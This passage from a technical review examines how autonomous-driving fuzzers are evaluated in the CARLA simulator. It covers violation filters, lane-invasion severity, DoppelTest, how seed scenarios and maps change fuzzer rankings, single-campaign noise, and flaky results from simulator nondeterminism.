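Simple filters can also assign blame wrongly. In both of the remaining false collisions, a vehicle made an illegal turn immediately after TM-Fuzzer created it. The filter also wrongly clears the ego vehicle if it cuts in front of a faster car and that car hits it from behind.

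The standstill filter could hide a bug that DriveFuzz found in 2022, in which CARLA's Behavior Agent stopped indefinitely when another vehicle was parked on the pavement. If the parked vehicle was ahead of the ego vehicle and within 10 metres of it, the filter would treat the standstill as justified. A better rule would check whether the ego vehicle could safely continue. Foretellix's *Unplanned Standing*, which documents a commercial checker, takes this approach and defines the fault as standing still or crawling without a valid reason.

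Researchers also disagree about what counts as a fault. Kim and colleagues count a crash against the ADS when another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind, but Yang and colleagues' filter would reject such crashes. All 100 crashes in Kim and colleagues' test of DriveFuzz's collision oracle were of this kind.

### How serious is a lane invasion?

Lane invasions were the most common violation for all three driving systems that Yang and colleagues tested. On InterFuser they made up 689 of the 1,186 unique violations that the five fuzzers found. About 70% of them happened at junctions, typically because the car didn't steer enough and entered the oncoming lane or hit the kerb. On straight roads, the main cause was that the car had just left a turn and hadn't steadied its steering.

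CARLA's lane invasion sensor records the same kind of event whether a wheel briefly touches the line or the car swerves into oncoming traffic. DriveFuzz found the most lane invasions on InterFuser, 176, but only 10 of them also involved a collision. ScenarioFuzz found 163, of which 29 involved a collision. Counting only lane invasions with a collision would therefore reverse the ranking of the two.

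Yang and colleagues blame DriveFuzz's selection of scenarios. They write that it selects a scenario for further mutation as soon as it detects a violation, without assessing the risk, and so spends too much time on similar events. But the 2022 algorithm moves to the next seed after a violation. Another possible explanation is that DriveFuzz ends the drive when the car crosses the line, before a collision can happen. Some drives in Cao and colleagues' DriveFuzz runs had several kinds of violation, though, so DriveFuzz may not always stop that promptly.

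A time limit such as the filter's 5 seconds separates minor crossings from serious ones only crudely. At 30 km/h, a car covers about 42 metres in 5 seconds. It could spend 4 seconds in the oncoming lane, narrowly miss another car and return to its own lane, and the filter would not report the crossing. Recording how long each crossing lasts would keep more information than discarding the short ones. For example, *scenoRITA* (Huai et al.) recorded how long the car drove on the markings between lanes to check for unsafe lane changes.

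When looking for bugs, it makes more sense to rank lane invasions by severity than to delete the mild ones. Every bug in Kim and colleagues' 2022 list that caused a lane invasion also caused a collision in another scenario, so a harmless crossing can be an early sign of a dangerous fault.

### Letting the ADS drive every car

DoppelTest, which Yang and colleagues call Doppel, runs a separate copy of the same ADS for every vehicle. Huai and colleagues reason that if two vehicles collide, at least one copy must have made a mistake, so the collision reveals a bug whichever car was responsible.

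DoppelTest works in four steps:

1. A genetic algorithm creates a scenario with at least two vehicles, their routes and starting times, any pedestrians, and the timing of the traffic lights.
2. DoppelTest assigns a copy of Apollo to each vehicle.
3. During the drive, it collects each vehicle's position, direction and speed, and sends them to the other copies in place of the output of Apollo's perception layer.
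4. It checks for collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and failures to produce a route.

The genetic algorithm favours scenarios with close encounters, conflicting routes, many different driving decisions and more violations. In one such scenario, a car crossed into the oncoming lane to overtake a stationary car, then stopped on the centre line to let an oncoming car pass. The oncoming car tried to go around the first car, which was blocking its lane, and also stopped on the line. When the first car continued back into its own lane, it hit the stationary car, which had started moving.

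In 240 hours of testing, DoppelTest found 165 scenarios with violations. Huai and colleagues checked them by hand and judged Apollo at fault in 123, which they sorted into eight types of bug. In the other 42, a pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way. Pedestrians in DoppelTest follow fixed routes and don't react to traffic, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

For comparison, one copy of Apollo drove for the same length of time among vehicles that kept a constant speed and ignored traffic rules. This produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions, and the researchers judged none to be Apollo's fault. In 1,097 of them, another vehicle hit Apollo from behind.

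This shows clearly why raw collision counts can mislead. But the constant-speed traffic doesn't represent a modern fuzzer well, and Huai and colleagues didn't run any of the published fuzzers. In Yang and colleagues' later sample, the ego vehicle was at fault in 22 of TM-Fuzzer's 34 collisions, so ordinary simulated traffic can reveal real mistakes by the driving system.

Fault is also a poor measure of severity. In 33 of DoppelTest's 123 scenarios, a car slowed at a stop sign to about 0.2 metres per second, far below walking pace, but didn't stop completely.

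DoppelTest averaged 47 seconds per scenario, partly because it doesn't simulate cameras or lidar. It therefore can't find faults in sensing or perception, which accounted for 9 of the 30 driving-system bugs that DriveFuzz found in 2022. Running InterFuser on every vehicle in CARLA would take much more computing power, because each vehicle would need sensor data and a neural network. Traffic made up entirely of one ADS also gives little evidence about how that ADS copes with a human driver who runs a red light.

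Yang and colleagues considered this approach for their comparison but found it hard to build into each fuzzer. It would also have changed the fuzzers they were comparing. AV-Fuzzer, for example, would have nothing left to mutate if the ADS drove every NPC vehicle.

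## How much do the starting scenarios affect which fuzzer wins?

Even when fuzzers share detectors, their violation counts are comparable only if they also start from similar scenarios. Suppose an ADS crosses a lane marking on one in ten drives that start at a crossroads, but on only one in fifty that start on a straight road. Two fuzzers mutate scenarios equally well and run 100 drives each. The first starts 80 drives at crossroads and 20 on straight roads, and the second does the reverse. On average, the first finds 8.4 lane invasions (80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.02) and the second finds 3.6. The first finds more than twice as many only because it starts more drives at crossroads.

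Those numbers are invented, but real seed sets differ in this way. Kim and colleagues, for example, placed a fifth of DriveFuzz's seeds near roundabouts. Naziri and Stocco avoided the problem in their comparison by running DriveFuzz on the same routes as Foresee. Yang and colleagues applied the same principle to five fuzzers.

Their results show that violations are spread unevenly over a map. The table gives the location of every unique lane invasion the five fuzzers found on InterFuser.

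| Map and location | AV-Fuzzer | DriveFuzz | SAMOTA | TM-Fuzzer | ScenarioFuzz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01, straight roads | 22 | 20 | 13 | 15 | 34 | 104 |
| Town01, T-junctions | 23 | 55 | 15 | 2 | 45 | 140 |
| Town05, straight roads | 26 | 25 | 4 | 11 | 37 | 103 |
| Town05, T-junctions | 8 | 30 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 87 |
| Town05, crossroads | 57 | 46 | 16 | 103 | 33 | 255 |

Town01 has no crossroads. In Town05, Yang and colleagues counted 255 lane invasions at crossroads and 103 on straight roads, but they didn't adjust for how long the car spent in each place or how often it passed through. Town05 has 13 crossroads and 9 T-junctions, so there were about 20 lane invasions per crossroads and 10 per T-junction. Crossroads may be harder to drive through, or the car may just have crossed them more often. Junctions take up far less of the network than the streets between them,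 so adjusting for distance would probably make them look worse. Either way, a fuzzer whose seeds pass through many crossroads has more chances to find a lane invasion.

### Seeds in ordinary fuzzing

Researchers who fuzz ordinary software have tested the effect of seeds more thoroughly, because their programs run much faster. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) started fuzzers from either an empty file or a small valid one. They compared AFL, a widely used fuzzer, with its variant AFLFast and with AFLNaive, which is AFL without code-coverage feedback. The numbers below are median crash counts after 24 hours, generally from at least 30 runs.

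| Program | Seed | AFL | AFLFast | AFLNaive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | Empty file | 382.5 | 369.5 | 0 |
| FFmpeg | Valid file | 102 | 129 | 5,000 |
| nm | Empty file | 448 | 1,239 | |
| nm | Valid file | 23 | 24 | |
| objdump | Empty file | 6.5 | 29 | |
| objdump | Valid file | 5 | 6 | |
| cxxfilt | Empty file | 540.5 | 1,400 | |
| cxxfilt | Valid file | 572.5 | 1,364 | |

On FFmpeg, a video-processing program, the valid file moved AFLNaive from last place to first. On nm, AFLFast's lead of almost three to one disappeared. On cxxfilt, the seed hardly mattered. A single change of seed can therefore reverse a comparison, although many of AFLNaive's 5,000 crashes may come from the same bug, so it did not necessarily find thousands of faults.

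The effect also occurs with newer fuzzers. In *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks*, Paaßen and Davi (2026) compared three fuzzers for Rust programs on 20 projects, running every experiment 30 times for 24 hours. They measured how quickly each fuzzer reached "unsafe" code, the parts of a Rust program where memory errors can occur. The table shows the number of projects on which each fuzzer did significantly better than the other.

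| Comparison | With sample files as seeds | With an empty file |
|---|---|---|
| afl.rs against cargo_fuzz | 6 to 2 | 6 to 6 |
| honggfuzz_rs against cargo_fuzz | 8 to 3 | 5 to 5 |
| honggfuzz_rs against afl.rs | 5 to 6 | 9 to 4 |

Cargo_fuzz was clearly the weakest of the three fuzzers when they started from sample files, but it matched the other two when they started from an empty file. With the empty file, afl.rs also fell well behind honggfuzz_rs.

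The origin of the seeds can matter too. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) ran four fuzzers on one program, first with seeds generated by the fuzzer LibFuzzer and then with seeds from another, AFL. Both LibFuzzer and AFL came last when given their own seeds. AFL came third with LibFuzzer's seeds, and LibFuzzer came second with AFL's. The probability that a random AFL run would beat a random LibFuzzer run fell from 85% with LibFuzzer's seeds to less than 1% with AFL's. A likely reason is that a fuzzer's own seeds already contain what it finds easily, so it has less left to discover.

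This makes it harder to define neutral seeds for driving. The generator that Yang and colleagues built takes from DriveFuzz and TM-Fuzzer its method of choosing routes and one of its three rules for placing NPC vehicles. Those two fuzzers therefore start from scenes closer to their usual ones than the other three do. That could help them, because their developers tuned them on such scenes, or it could hurt them, as AFL's seeds hurt AFL.

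Testing on only one program can also exaggerate the effect of the seeds. Wolff and colleagues tested fuzzers on 11 programs and drew a new random set of seeds for each trial. Differences between the sets had a fairly small effect on the fuzzers' ranking, much smaller than the effect of program size.

Sample files don't help every fuzzer on every program. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021) found that AFL did significantly better with sample files on 12 programs and with an empty file on 6. AFL also found five bugs from the empty file that it never found from the samples.

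These experiments support sharing seeds, but they don't measure how large the effect is for driving. An empty file and a valid video are about as different as two seeds can be. Driving has no real equivalent of the empty file, because every scenario needs at least a map and a route.

### Five fuzzers from the same seeds

Yang and colleagues tested AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz, SAMOTA, TM-Fuzzer and ScenarioFuzz on InterFuser, LMDrive and Autoware. They used the four datasets of 100 generated scenarios described earlier, two for Town01 and two for Town05. Each campaign lasted 10 hours, with each drive limited to 10 minutes. Every fuzzer ran in a container with the same share of processor, memory and graphics card, and used the same six violation detectors.

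InterFuser and LMDrive were tested on all four datasets. Autoware was tested only in Town01, because a fault in its map file for Town05 could stop it from changing lanes or finding a route. Yang and colleagues also switched off the red-light detector for Autoware, whose traffic-light module didn't work reliably with CARLA. LMDrive ran on a faster computer than the other two systems, so the counts are better for comparing fuzzers on the same ADS than for comparing different ADSs.

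The table shows the number of unique violations each fuzzer found.

| ADS, map and dataset | AV-Fuzzer | DriveFuzz | SAMOTA | TM-Fuzzer | ScenarioFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, Town01, set 1 | 36 | 69 | 26 | 54 | 84 |
| InterFuser, Town01, set 2 | 32 | 57 | 28 | 54 | 78 |
| *Average* | 34 | 63 | 27 | 54 | 81 |
| InterFuser, Town05, set 1 | 62 | 62 | 25 | 113 | 70 |
| InterFuser, Town05, set 2 | 64 | 64 | 28 | 119 | 61 |
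| *Average* | 63 | 63 | 26.5 | 116 | 65.5 |
| LMDrive, Town01, set 1 | 54 | 48 | 46 | 40 | 59 |
| LMDrive, Town01, set 2 | 50 | 57 | 32 | 52 | 63 |
| *Average* | 52 | 52.5 | 39 | 46 | 61 |
| LMDrive, Town05, set 1 | 44 | 56 | 10 | 67 | 61 |
| LMDrive, Town05, set 2 | 49 | 59 | 50 | 57 | 68 |
| *Average* | 46.5 | 57.5 | 30 | 62 | 64.5 |
| Autoware, Town01, set 1 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 35 |
| Autoware, Town01, set 2 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 30 | 37 |
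| *Average* | 20.5 | 23 | 17.5 | 33 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues give ScenarioFuzz's result for Autoware with set 2 as 39 in their text but 37 in their table. The table is probably right, because only 37 gives their reported average of 36.

A fuzzer's results can change greatly from one map to another. On InterFuser, TM-Fuzzer averaged 54 violations in Town01, where it came third, and 116 in Town05, where it came first.

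The second is that results can change between two datasets for the same map. Their most striking example is SAMOTA on LMDrive in Town05, which found 10 violations from one dataset and 50 from the other. They also point to two changes in the ranking:

- On InterFuser in Town05, ScenarioFuzz beat DriveFuzz by 70 to 62 with set 1 but lost by 61 to 64 with set 2.
- On Autoware in Town01, TM-Fuzzer beat ScenarioFuzz by 36 to 35 with set 1 but lost by 30 to 37 with set 2.

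Across the five combinations of ADS and map, ten of the 50 pairings of fuzzers reverse order when the dataset changes. The largest swing for first place is on LMDrive in Town05, where TM-Fuzzer led ScenarioFuzz by 67 to 61 with one dataset and trailed it by 57 to 68 with the other.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the starting scenarios have a "substantial influence" on a fuzzer's performance, but they say only that the scenarios "may impact" it in their abstract. Later in the paper, they describe the five fuzzers as performing consistently across multiple driving scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with a substantial influence.

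### One campaign per dataset

The experiment took about 500 hours. InterFuser and LMDrive each used four datasets and Autoware used two, which makes ten combinations of ADS and dataset. Running five fuzzers for 10 hours on each combination takes exactly 500 hours, so there was time for only one campaign per fuzzer on each. Yang and colleagues confirm this when they describe their code coverage results, where they count four runs per fuzzer for InterFuser and LMDrive and two for Autoware.

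Running only one campaign per dataset is a serious problem for the second conclusion. Fuzzers make random choices, so two campaigns from the same dataset would also give different counts. When a fuzzer finds 70 violations from one dataset and 61 from another, the difference could come from the scenarios, luck or both.

Luck can have a large effect on which fuzzer appears to win. When Klees and colleagues tested AFL and AFLFast on FFmpeg, starting from an empty file, the two fuzzers had almost the same median number of crashes. But AFL's best run found about 550 crashes and AFLFast's worst found about 150, so anyone who saw only those two runs would have concluded that AFL was clearly better.

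The next table compares the differences between datasets with the differences between maps. A "sets" column gives the difference between a fuzzer's two results on one map, and a "maps" column gives the difference between its averages for Town01 and Town05.

| Fuzzer | InterFuser: sets, Town01 | InterFuser: sets, Town05 | InterFuser: maps | LMDrive: sets, Town01 | LMDrive: sets, Town05 | LMDrive: maps | Autoware: sets, Town01 |
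|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 4 | 2 | 29 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| DriveFuzz | 12 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| SAMOTA | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 14 | 40 | 9 | 5 |
| TM-Fuzzer | 0 | 6 | 62 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 6 | 9 | 15.5 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 | 2 |

The median gap between two datasets for the same map is 5 violations. Apart from SAMOTA's 40, none is larger than 14.

Even identical campaigns would find different numbers of violations by chance. If violations occurred independently, the count would have a standard deviation of about the square root of its average, so the difference between two campaigns that both average 60 would have a standard deviation of √(60 + 60), or about 11. By this measure, 24 of the 25 gaps between datasets are unremarkable, at no more than 1.6 standard deviations, while SAMOTA's gap of 40 is about five standard deviations. This is only a rough guide,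 since one awkward scenario can lead to many similar failures, and so real violations aren't fully independent. But it suggests that luck alone could produce nearly all the differences that Yang and colleagues attribute to the dataset.

The same goes for the reversals, because two equally good fuzzers will swap places by chance in about half of all repeats, even if the seeds never change. In the two reversals that Yang and colleagues describe, the leads were between 1 and 8 violations, which is well within the normal variation.

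The totals point the same way. Adding up all five fuzzers gives almost the same number of violations for both datasets in most cases:

| ADS and map | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, Town01 | 269 | 249 |
| InterFuser, Town05 | 332 | 336 |
| LMDrive, Town01 | 247 | 254 |
| LMDrive, Town05 | 238 | 283 |
| Autoware, Town01 | 129 | 131 |

The one large difference was 45 extra violations, and SAMOTA accounts for 40 of them. In Town01, the ego vehicle's route crosses an NPC's route 66 times in set 2 and 42 times in set 1. Despite the extra crossings, InterFuser had slightly fewer failures with set 2, and the other two systems had almost the same number with both sets.

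Yang and colleagues ran TM-Fuzzer on InterFuser in Town01 for an extra 10 hours to test their filters, which is close to a repeat of their main experiment. Before filtering, the detectors reported a total of 36 collisions, lane invasions and standstills. In the main experiment, TM-Fuzzer had found exactly 54 violations with each Town01 dataset. The new result suggests that this match was partly a coincidence and that TM-Fuzzer is less stable than the match implies. The comparison is imperfect because the 36 reports cover only three types of violation and Yang and colleagues don't specify which scenarios the extra campaign started from.

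### Which findings survive?

The change in TM-Fuzzer's results on InterFuser is too large to be chance. Even with the extra campaign included, it found 36, 54 and 54 violations in Town01, compared with 113 and 119 in Town05. The reversal in rank between TM-Fuzzer and ScenarioFuzz is equally clear. ScenarioFuzz led by 30 and 24 violations in Town01, but TM-Fuzzer led by 43 and 58 in Town05. AV-Fuzzer's rise from an average of 34 to 63 also looks reliable, because its results on each map were within 4 of each other.

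Other differences between the maps are less certain:

- **ScenarioFuzz on InterFuser** fell from 84 and 78 in Town01 to 70 and 61 in Town05. The drop is probably real, but the lowest Town01 result is only 8 above the highest Town05 result.
- **TM-Fuzzer on LMDrive** rose from 40 and 52 to 67 and 57. This fits the pattern on InterFuser, but the gap between 52 and 57 is small. If the map made no difference at all, both results from one map would still beat both from the other a third of the time.
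- **SAMOTA on LMDrive** fell from an average of 39 to 30, which Yang and colleagues present as a decline. The 30 is the average of 10 and 50, so it doesn't describe either campaign and is poor evidence of a trend.

Yang and colleagues also write that their Town01 results contradict the claim by TM-Fuzzer's developers that it outperforms DriveFuzz. In that town, DriveFuzz beat TM-Fuzzer on InterFuser by 69 to 54 with one dataset and 57 to 54 with the other, but TM-Fuzzer won both times on Autoware. A safer conclusion is that TM-Fuzzer's large advantage over DriveFuzz in Town05 doesn't carry over to InterFuser in Town01.

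The difference between SAMOTA's 10 violations on one dataset and 50 on the other remains the best candidate for a real effect of the dataset. But simulator problems could also explain the low count. Yang and colleagues report that CARLA sometimes became unstable and crashed during long experiments, although they added code to handle this. SAMOTA's random choices could also have led its search into an unproductive area. Running SAMOTA again on both datasets would be the obvious check.

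The experiment gives strong evidence that the choice of map can change which fuzzer wins, but only weak evidence that the choice between two similar datasets can. Starting scenarios on the same map may still matter. Both datasets for a map come from the same generator and differ only in their random seed, so comparing them shows the effect of random variation. It doesn't test the original worry, which was that starting from busy junctions might give a different result from starting on empty roads. Wang and colleagues' experiment came closer to testing this because it compared two different kinds of starting scenarios. DriveFuzz found 58% more failing scenarios when it started from ScenarioFuzz's map regions instead of its own random routes.

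To reduce bias, Yang and colleagues recommend using several maps, with several datasets for each, and averaging the results. This is better than relying on one map, but the average still depends on the mix of maps. On InterFuser, TM-Fuzzer wins with an average of 85 against ScenarioFuzz's 73.25 when both towns have equal weight. ScenarioFuzz would win if Town05 had less than about 35% of the weight.

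The winner also depended on when the campaigns stopped. After five hours on InterFuser, ScenarioFuzz was slightly ahead, averaging 61 violations to TM-Fuzzer's 58.5.

### Why would the map matter?

Yang and colleagues suggest that TM-Fuzzer benefits from roads with several lanes. The extra lanes give it more places to add vehicles, so it can create overtaking and lane changes that would be impossible on Town01's single-lane roads. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have done so, for example, by limiting TM-Fuzzer to one lane in Town05.

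Their own data on lane invasions suggest a somewhat different explanation. The table splits each fuzzer's average number of violations per campaign on InterFuser into lane invasions and other violations.

| Fuzzer | Lane invasions, Town01 | Lane invasions, Town05 | Other violations, Town01 | Other violations, Town05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 22.5 | 45.5 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| DriveFuzz | 37.5 | 50.5 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
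| SAMOTA | 14 | 19 | 13 | 7.5 |
| TM-Fuzzer | 8.5 | 65.5 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 39.5 | 42 | 41.5 | 23.5 |

Lane invasions make up 57 of the 62 extra violations that TM-Fuzzer found in Town05. Most of them happened at crossroads, which Town01 doesn't have. TM-Fuzzer's total on straight roads fell from 15 to 11, which suggests that overtaking on multi-lane roads wasn't the main cause, since that should have increased lane invasions there too. But the crossroads in Town05 may be difficult partly because they have several lanes, so the two explanations overlap. A map with crossroads but only single-lane roads would help separate them.

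The ADS probably matters too. TM-Fuzzer found 62 more violations in InterFuser when it moved to Town05, but only 16 more in LMDrive. Town05's extra room for traffic should have helped against both. InterFuser often steered too little when turning at junctions, which may explain much of the difference.

Without lane invasions, TM-Fuzzer comes first on both maps, although it leads ScenarioFuzz by only 4 violations in Town01. The reversal between the two fuzzers therefore depends on counting every lane invasion, including the harmless ones.

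The other cause Yang and colleagues propose is that some fuzzers depend heavily on their starting scenarios. A poor start could keep SAMOTA's search away from dangerous scenarios, and unusual seeds could mislead ScenarioFuzz's neural network.

They didn't test this either, and the results give little support for the part about ScenarioFuzz. Its two results for the same map differed by an average of 5.6 violations. The average difference was 6.4 for DriveFuzz, which has no neural network, and 6.8 for TM-Fuzzer. SAMOTA's was 12.8, but it would be 6 without the one gap of 40.

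## Does the same scenario give the same result twice?

The ADS may crash in one drive and finish another safely even if the fuzzer gives CARLA exactly the same scenario both times, so luck affects a campaign beyond the fuzzer's own random choices. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each without changing the scenarios or the ADS. Forty of the scenarios (31%) were flaky, meaning that the number of violations differed between runs.

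In one flaky scenario, the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop. In some runs it crossed safely, and in others it hit the red car. Sometimes the two cars blocked each other, and sometimes the ego vehicle tried to force its way out of the deadlock and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

### How identical inputs lead to different drives

Timing is one cause of differing results. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the simulator by default runs as fast as it can without waiting for the program that controls the car. If that program takes slightly longer to process an image, its brake command arrives in a later frame. At 30 km/h, the car travels 42 centimetres further before braking if the command is delayed by one 0.05-second frame. The length of a frame can also vary to keep pace with real time, and an older CARLA page, *Configuring the simulation*, lists runs with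 variable frame lengths as not repeatable.

The order of calculations can also change the result. Computers round decimal numbers, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that rounding doesn't make runs differ by itself, because the same order always produces the same error. But a simulator splits its work among threads, which run side by side, and the operating system decides when each one gets the processor. The order can therefore change between runs, which is more likely on a busy machine.

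NPC traffic adds randomness. CARLA's Traffic Manager, which drives NPCs on autopilot, also runs each stage of its work on a separate thread, according to CARLA's *Traffic Manager* documentation.

The ADS can make results vary even if the simulator is perfectly repeatable. In Apollo and Autoware, each module publishes messages at its own pace, and the planner works with the latest ones. If a message about the car's position arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses the previous one. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that both planners always produce the same path from the same messages, but the messages they read change between runs.

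Some components give different outputs for the same input. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 runs of the same simulation gave different results because the ROS 2 components ran asynchronously and the motion controller used a solver that wasn't repeatable.

A neural network doesn't necessarily have this problem. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran the networks of TransFuser and Pylot, a modular ADS, separately from the simulator and detected no variation. But a network can react strongly to a tiny change in an image, and they noticed that CARLA adds random noise to its camera images.

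### How a small shift misleads a fuzzer

A few centimetres can change the outcome of a near miss. If the car brakes one frame late, it travels another 42 centimetres first, which could easily move the drive into or out of the 66-centimetre window in which Autoware clipped Kim and colleagues' obstacle.

Another car's path can also shift between runs. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a larger follow-up to their 2025 study, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe a car that cuts in on a three-lane motorway. In one run, the car got ahead of the ego vehicle before changing lane, and the severe collision that followed ended the ego vehicle's drive. In another, it cut in while still behind, and the ego vehicle recovered from a milder collision and finished the route. Ten runs of this scenario produced six different sets of violations.

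Feedback scores can vary between runs even when none contains a violation. With *c* = 10, DriveFuzz's distance term (*c*/*md*) rises from 25 to 50 if the car passes a van at 20 centimetres instead of 40. A shift from 2.4 to 2.2 metres adds less than half a point. The score is therefore least stable for near misses, which matter most to the search.

If four mutated versions of a scenario are equally dangerous, DriveFuzz keeps whichever one happened to produce the worst drive, and a second run would probably give that version an ordinary score. Fuzzers that train a neural network on earlier drives have a related problem, because they train it on "safe" labels that another run might have reversed.

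Scores seem to vary more often than verdicts in Amini and colleagues' data. They ran 1,000 scenarios ten times each with CARLA's own autopilot as the ADS. The verdict on whether the car came too close to another vehicle changed between runs in 66 scenarios. In 645, the distance itself varied by more than 5% of the largest variation they saw for that measure.

### How far do the cars drift?

Chance and colleagues measured CARLA's repeatability without an ADS. In CARLA 0.9.6, cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints through a T-junction, with the simulator in synchronous mode and a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. They ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times and used other programs to load the processor and graphics card to as much as 95%. The table shows the standard deviation of a road user's position at the moment when it was largest.

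| Scenario | All conditions | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The 59 centimetres is a standard deviation, so some runs must have been further than that from the average. In that scenario, a second car that wasn't involved in the collision also began to drift about five seconds later, so a collision can disturb traffic elsewhere in the scene.

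Large deviations can be rare. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, but the other three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, ten repeats would show no such deviation 97% of the time.

### How often does the verdict change?

Amini and colleagues ran each scenario ten times, using synchronous mode and fixed random seeds, and checked whether the pass/fail verdict changed. They also tested BeamNG, a simulator with its own built-in driver. The table gives the share of scenarios that passed a check in some runs and failed it in others.

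| Set-up | Scenarios | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, autopilot | 1,000 | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 100 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, no other traffic, one-lane road | 1,000 | 1% | | | |

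The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so the choice of simulator alone is a poor guide to how flaky a test will be. An empty road leaves few opportunities for a small difference to grow. Amini and colleagues suggest that TransFuser was flakier than Pylot because Pylot's separate controller can correct some of the errors in its networks' output. That is plausible, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

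The two studies by Osikowicz and colleagues used TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser. The 2025 study cut the CARLA Leaderboard's long routes into pieces of about five minutes. The follow-up used 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous event, and found that 96 (44%) were flaky. Collisions with vehicles and failures to keep up with traffic varied most, while red-light violations hardly varied.

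They also tested MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, with a simple neural-network driver. None of the 200 scenarios was flaky in the 2025 tests, and 3 of 1,000 were flaky in the follow-up. MetaDrive's scenarios have no pedestrians or cyclists, so CARLA's game engine may not explain the whole difference in flakiness.

### Why do the CARLA results disagree?

In Chance and colleagues' tests, cars stayed within a centimetre of their average paths until a collision, as long as the load was moderate. But in the follow-up by Osikowicz and colleagues, all 220 CARLA scenarios differed between runs, 217 of them within the first three sensor observations.

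Both results can be right, because they measure different things. An observation includes camera images and lidar data, so a tiny difference in an image counts even if every car is in the same place. Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between runs fell below 10% within 12 seconds, but they calculate this figure by multiplying the similarities of every observation and every driving command, so small differences compound. At 20 steps a second and two factors per step, 12 seconds gives 480 factors, so a total of 10% corresponds to about 99.5% similarity per factor.

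Repeatability also depends on what drives the car. Chance and colleagues' cars followed waypoints regardless of what the cameras recorded. An ADS reacts to its sensors and the traffic reacts to the ADS, so a small difference can grow with each step. This probably explains much of the gap between centimetres of drift and flakiness rates of 31% and 44%.

CARLA's version is a weaker explanation. Version 0.9.11 added a deterministic mode for NPC traffic (CARLA, 2020). Chance and colleagues used 0.9.6 and the 2025 study used 0.9.10.1, so neither could have used the mode. The follow-up used 0.9.15, which has the mode, but found more flakiness. It also used more eventful routes and added a check for driving too slowly, which was the most variable check, so its result doesn't show that CARLA got worse.

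The studies also define flakiness differently. Osikowicz and colleagues call a scenario flaky if the car has two collisions in one run and three in another, whereas Amini and colleagues require the result to change between pass and fail. Some of the variation is only in how collisions are counted. In the flakiest scenario in the 2025 study, a bug made the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions. Yang and colleagues' rule for duplicates might merge the extra reports, but it can't add a collision that CARLA failed to report.

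### How many runs does it take to see a failure?

If a scenario fails in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in five runs is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

| Runs | Chance of missing the failure every time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 4% |

When new scenarios are as likely to fail as old ones, a fuzzer finds more failures by running new scenarios than by repeating old ones. If each scenario fails in 30% of runs, a fuzzer with 100 drives can expect to find 30 failures by running 100 scenarios once, but only about 17 by running 20 scenarios five times each. It makes more sense to save reruns for failures the fuzzer has already reported.

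Amini and colleagues compared one run per scenario with ten in a random search of 1,000 scenarios in total. For Pylot, the number of scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle rose from 19 with one run to 66 with ten. This suggests that those 66 scenarios fail in about 29% of runs on average (19 ÷ 66), close to the rate in the invented example. The ten-run version also used ten times as many simulations, so the comparison shows how much a single run misses, not which search is more efficient.

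Their results for CARLA's autopilot are harder to accept. With ten runs, the number of scenarios that failed the same check rose from 0 to 645, but only 66 of 1,000 scenarios changed verdict in their own flakiness test. Rerunning scenarios can't reveal hundreds of new failures if so few are flaky.

### Settings that reduce the variation

In synchronous mode, CARLA waits for a signal from the controlling program before each step, so a slow ADS no longer misses frames. With a fixed time step, every frame covers the same amount of simulated time. To make NPC traffic repeatable, the tester also has to give the Traffic Manager a random seed and switch it to synchronous mode. According to CARLA's 2020 announcement, traffic cannot be deterministic in asynchronous mode. The tutorial in CARLA's *Traffic manager* uses all of these settings, with a step of 0.05 seconds.

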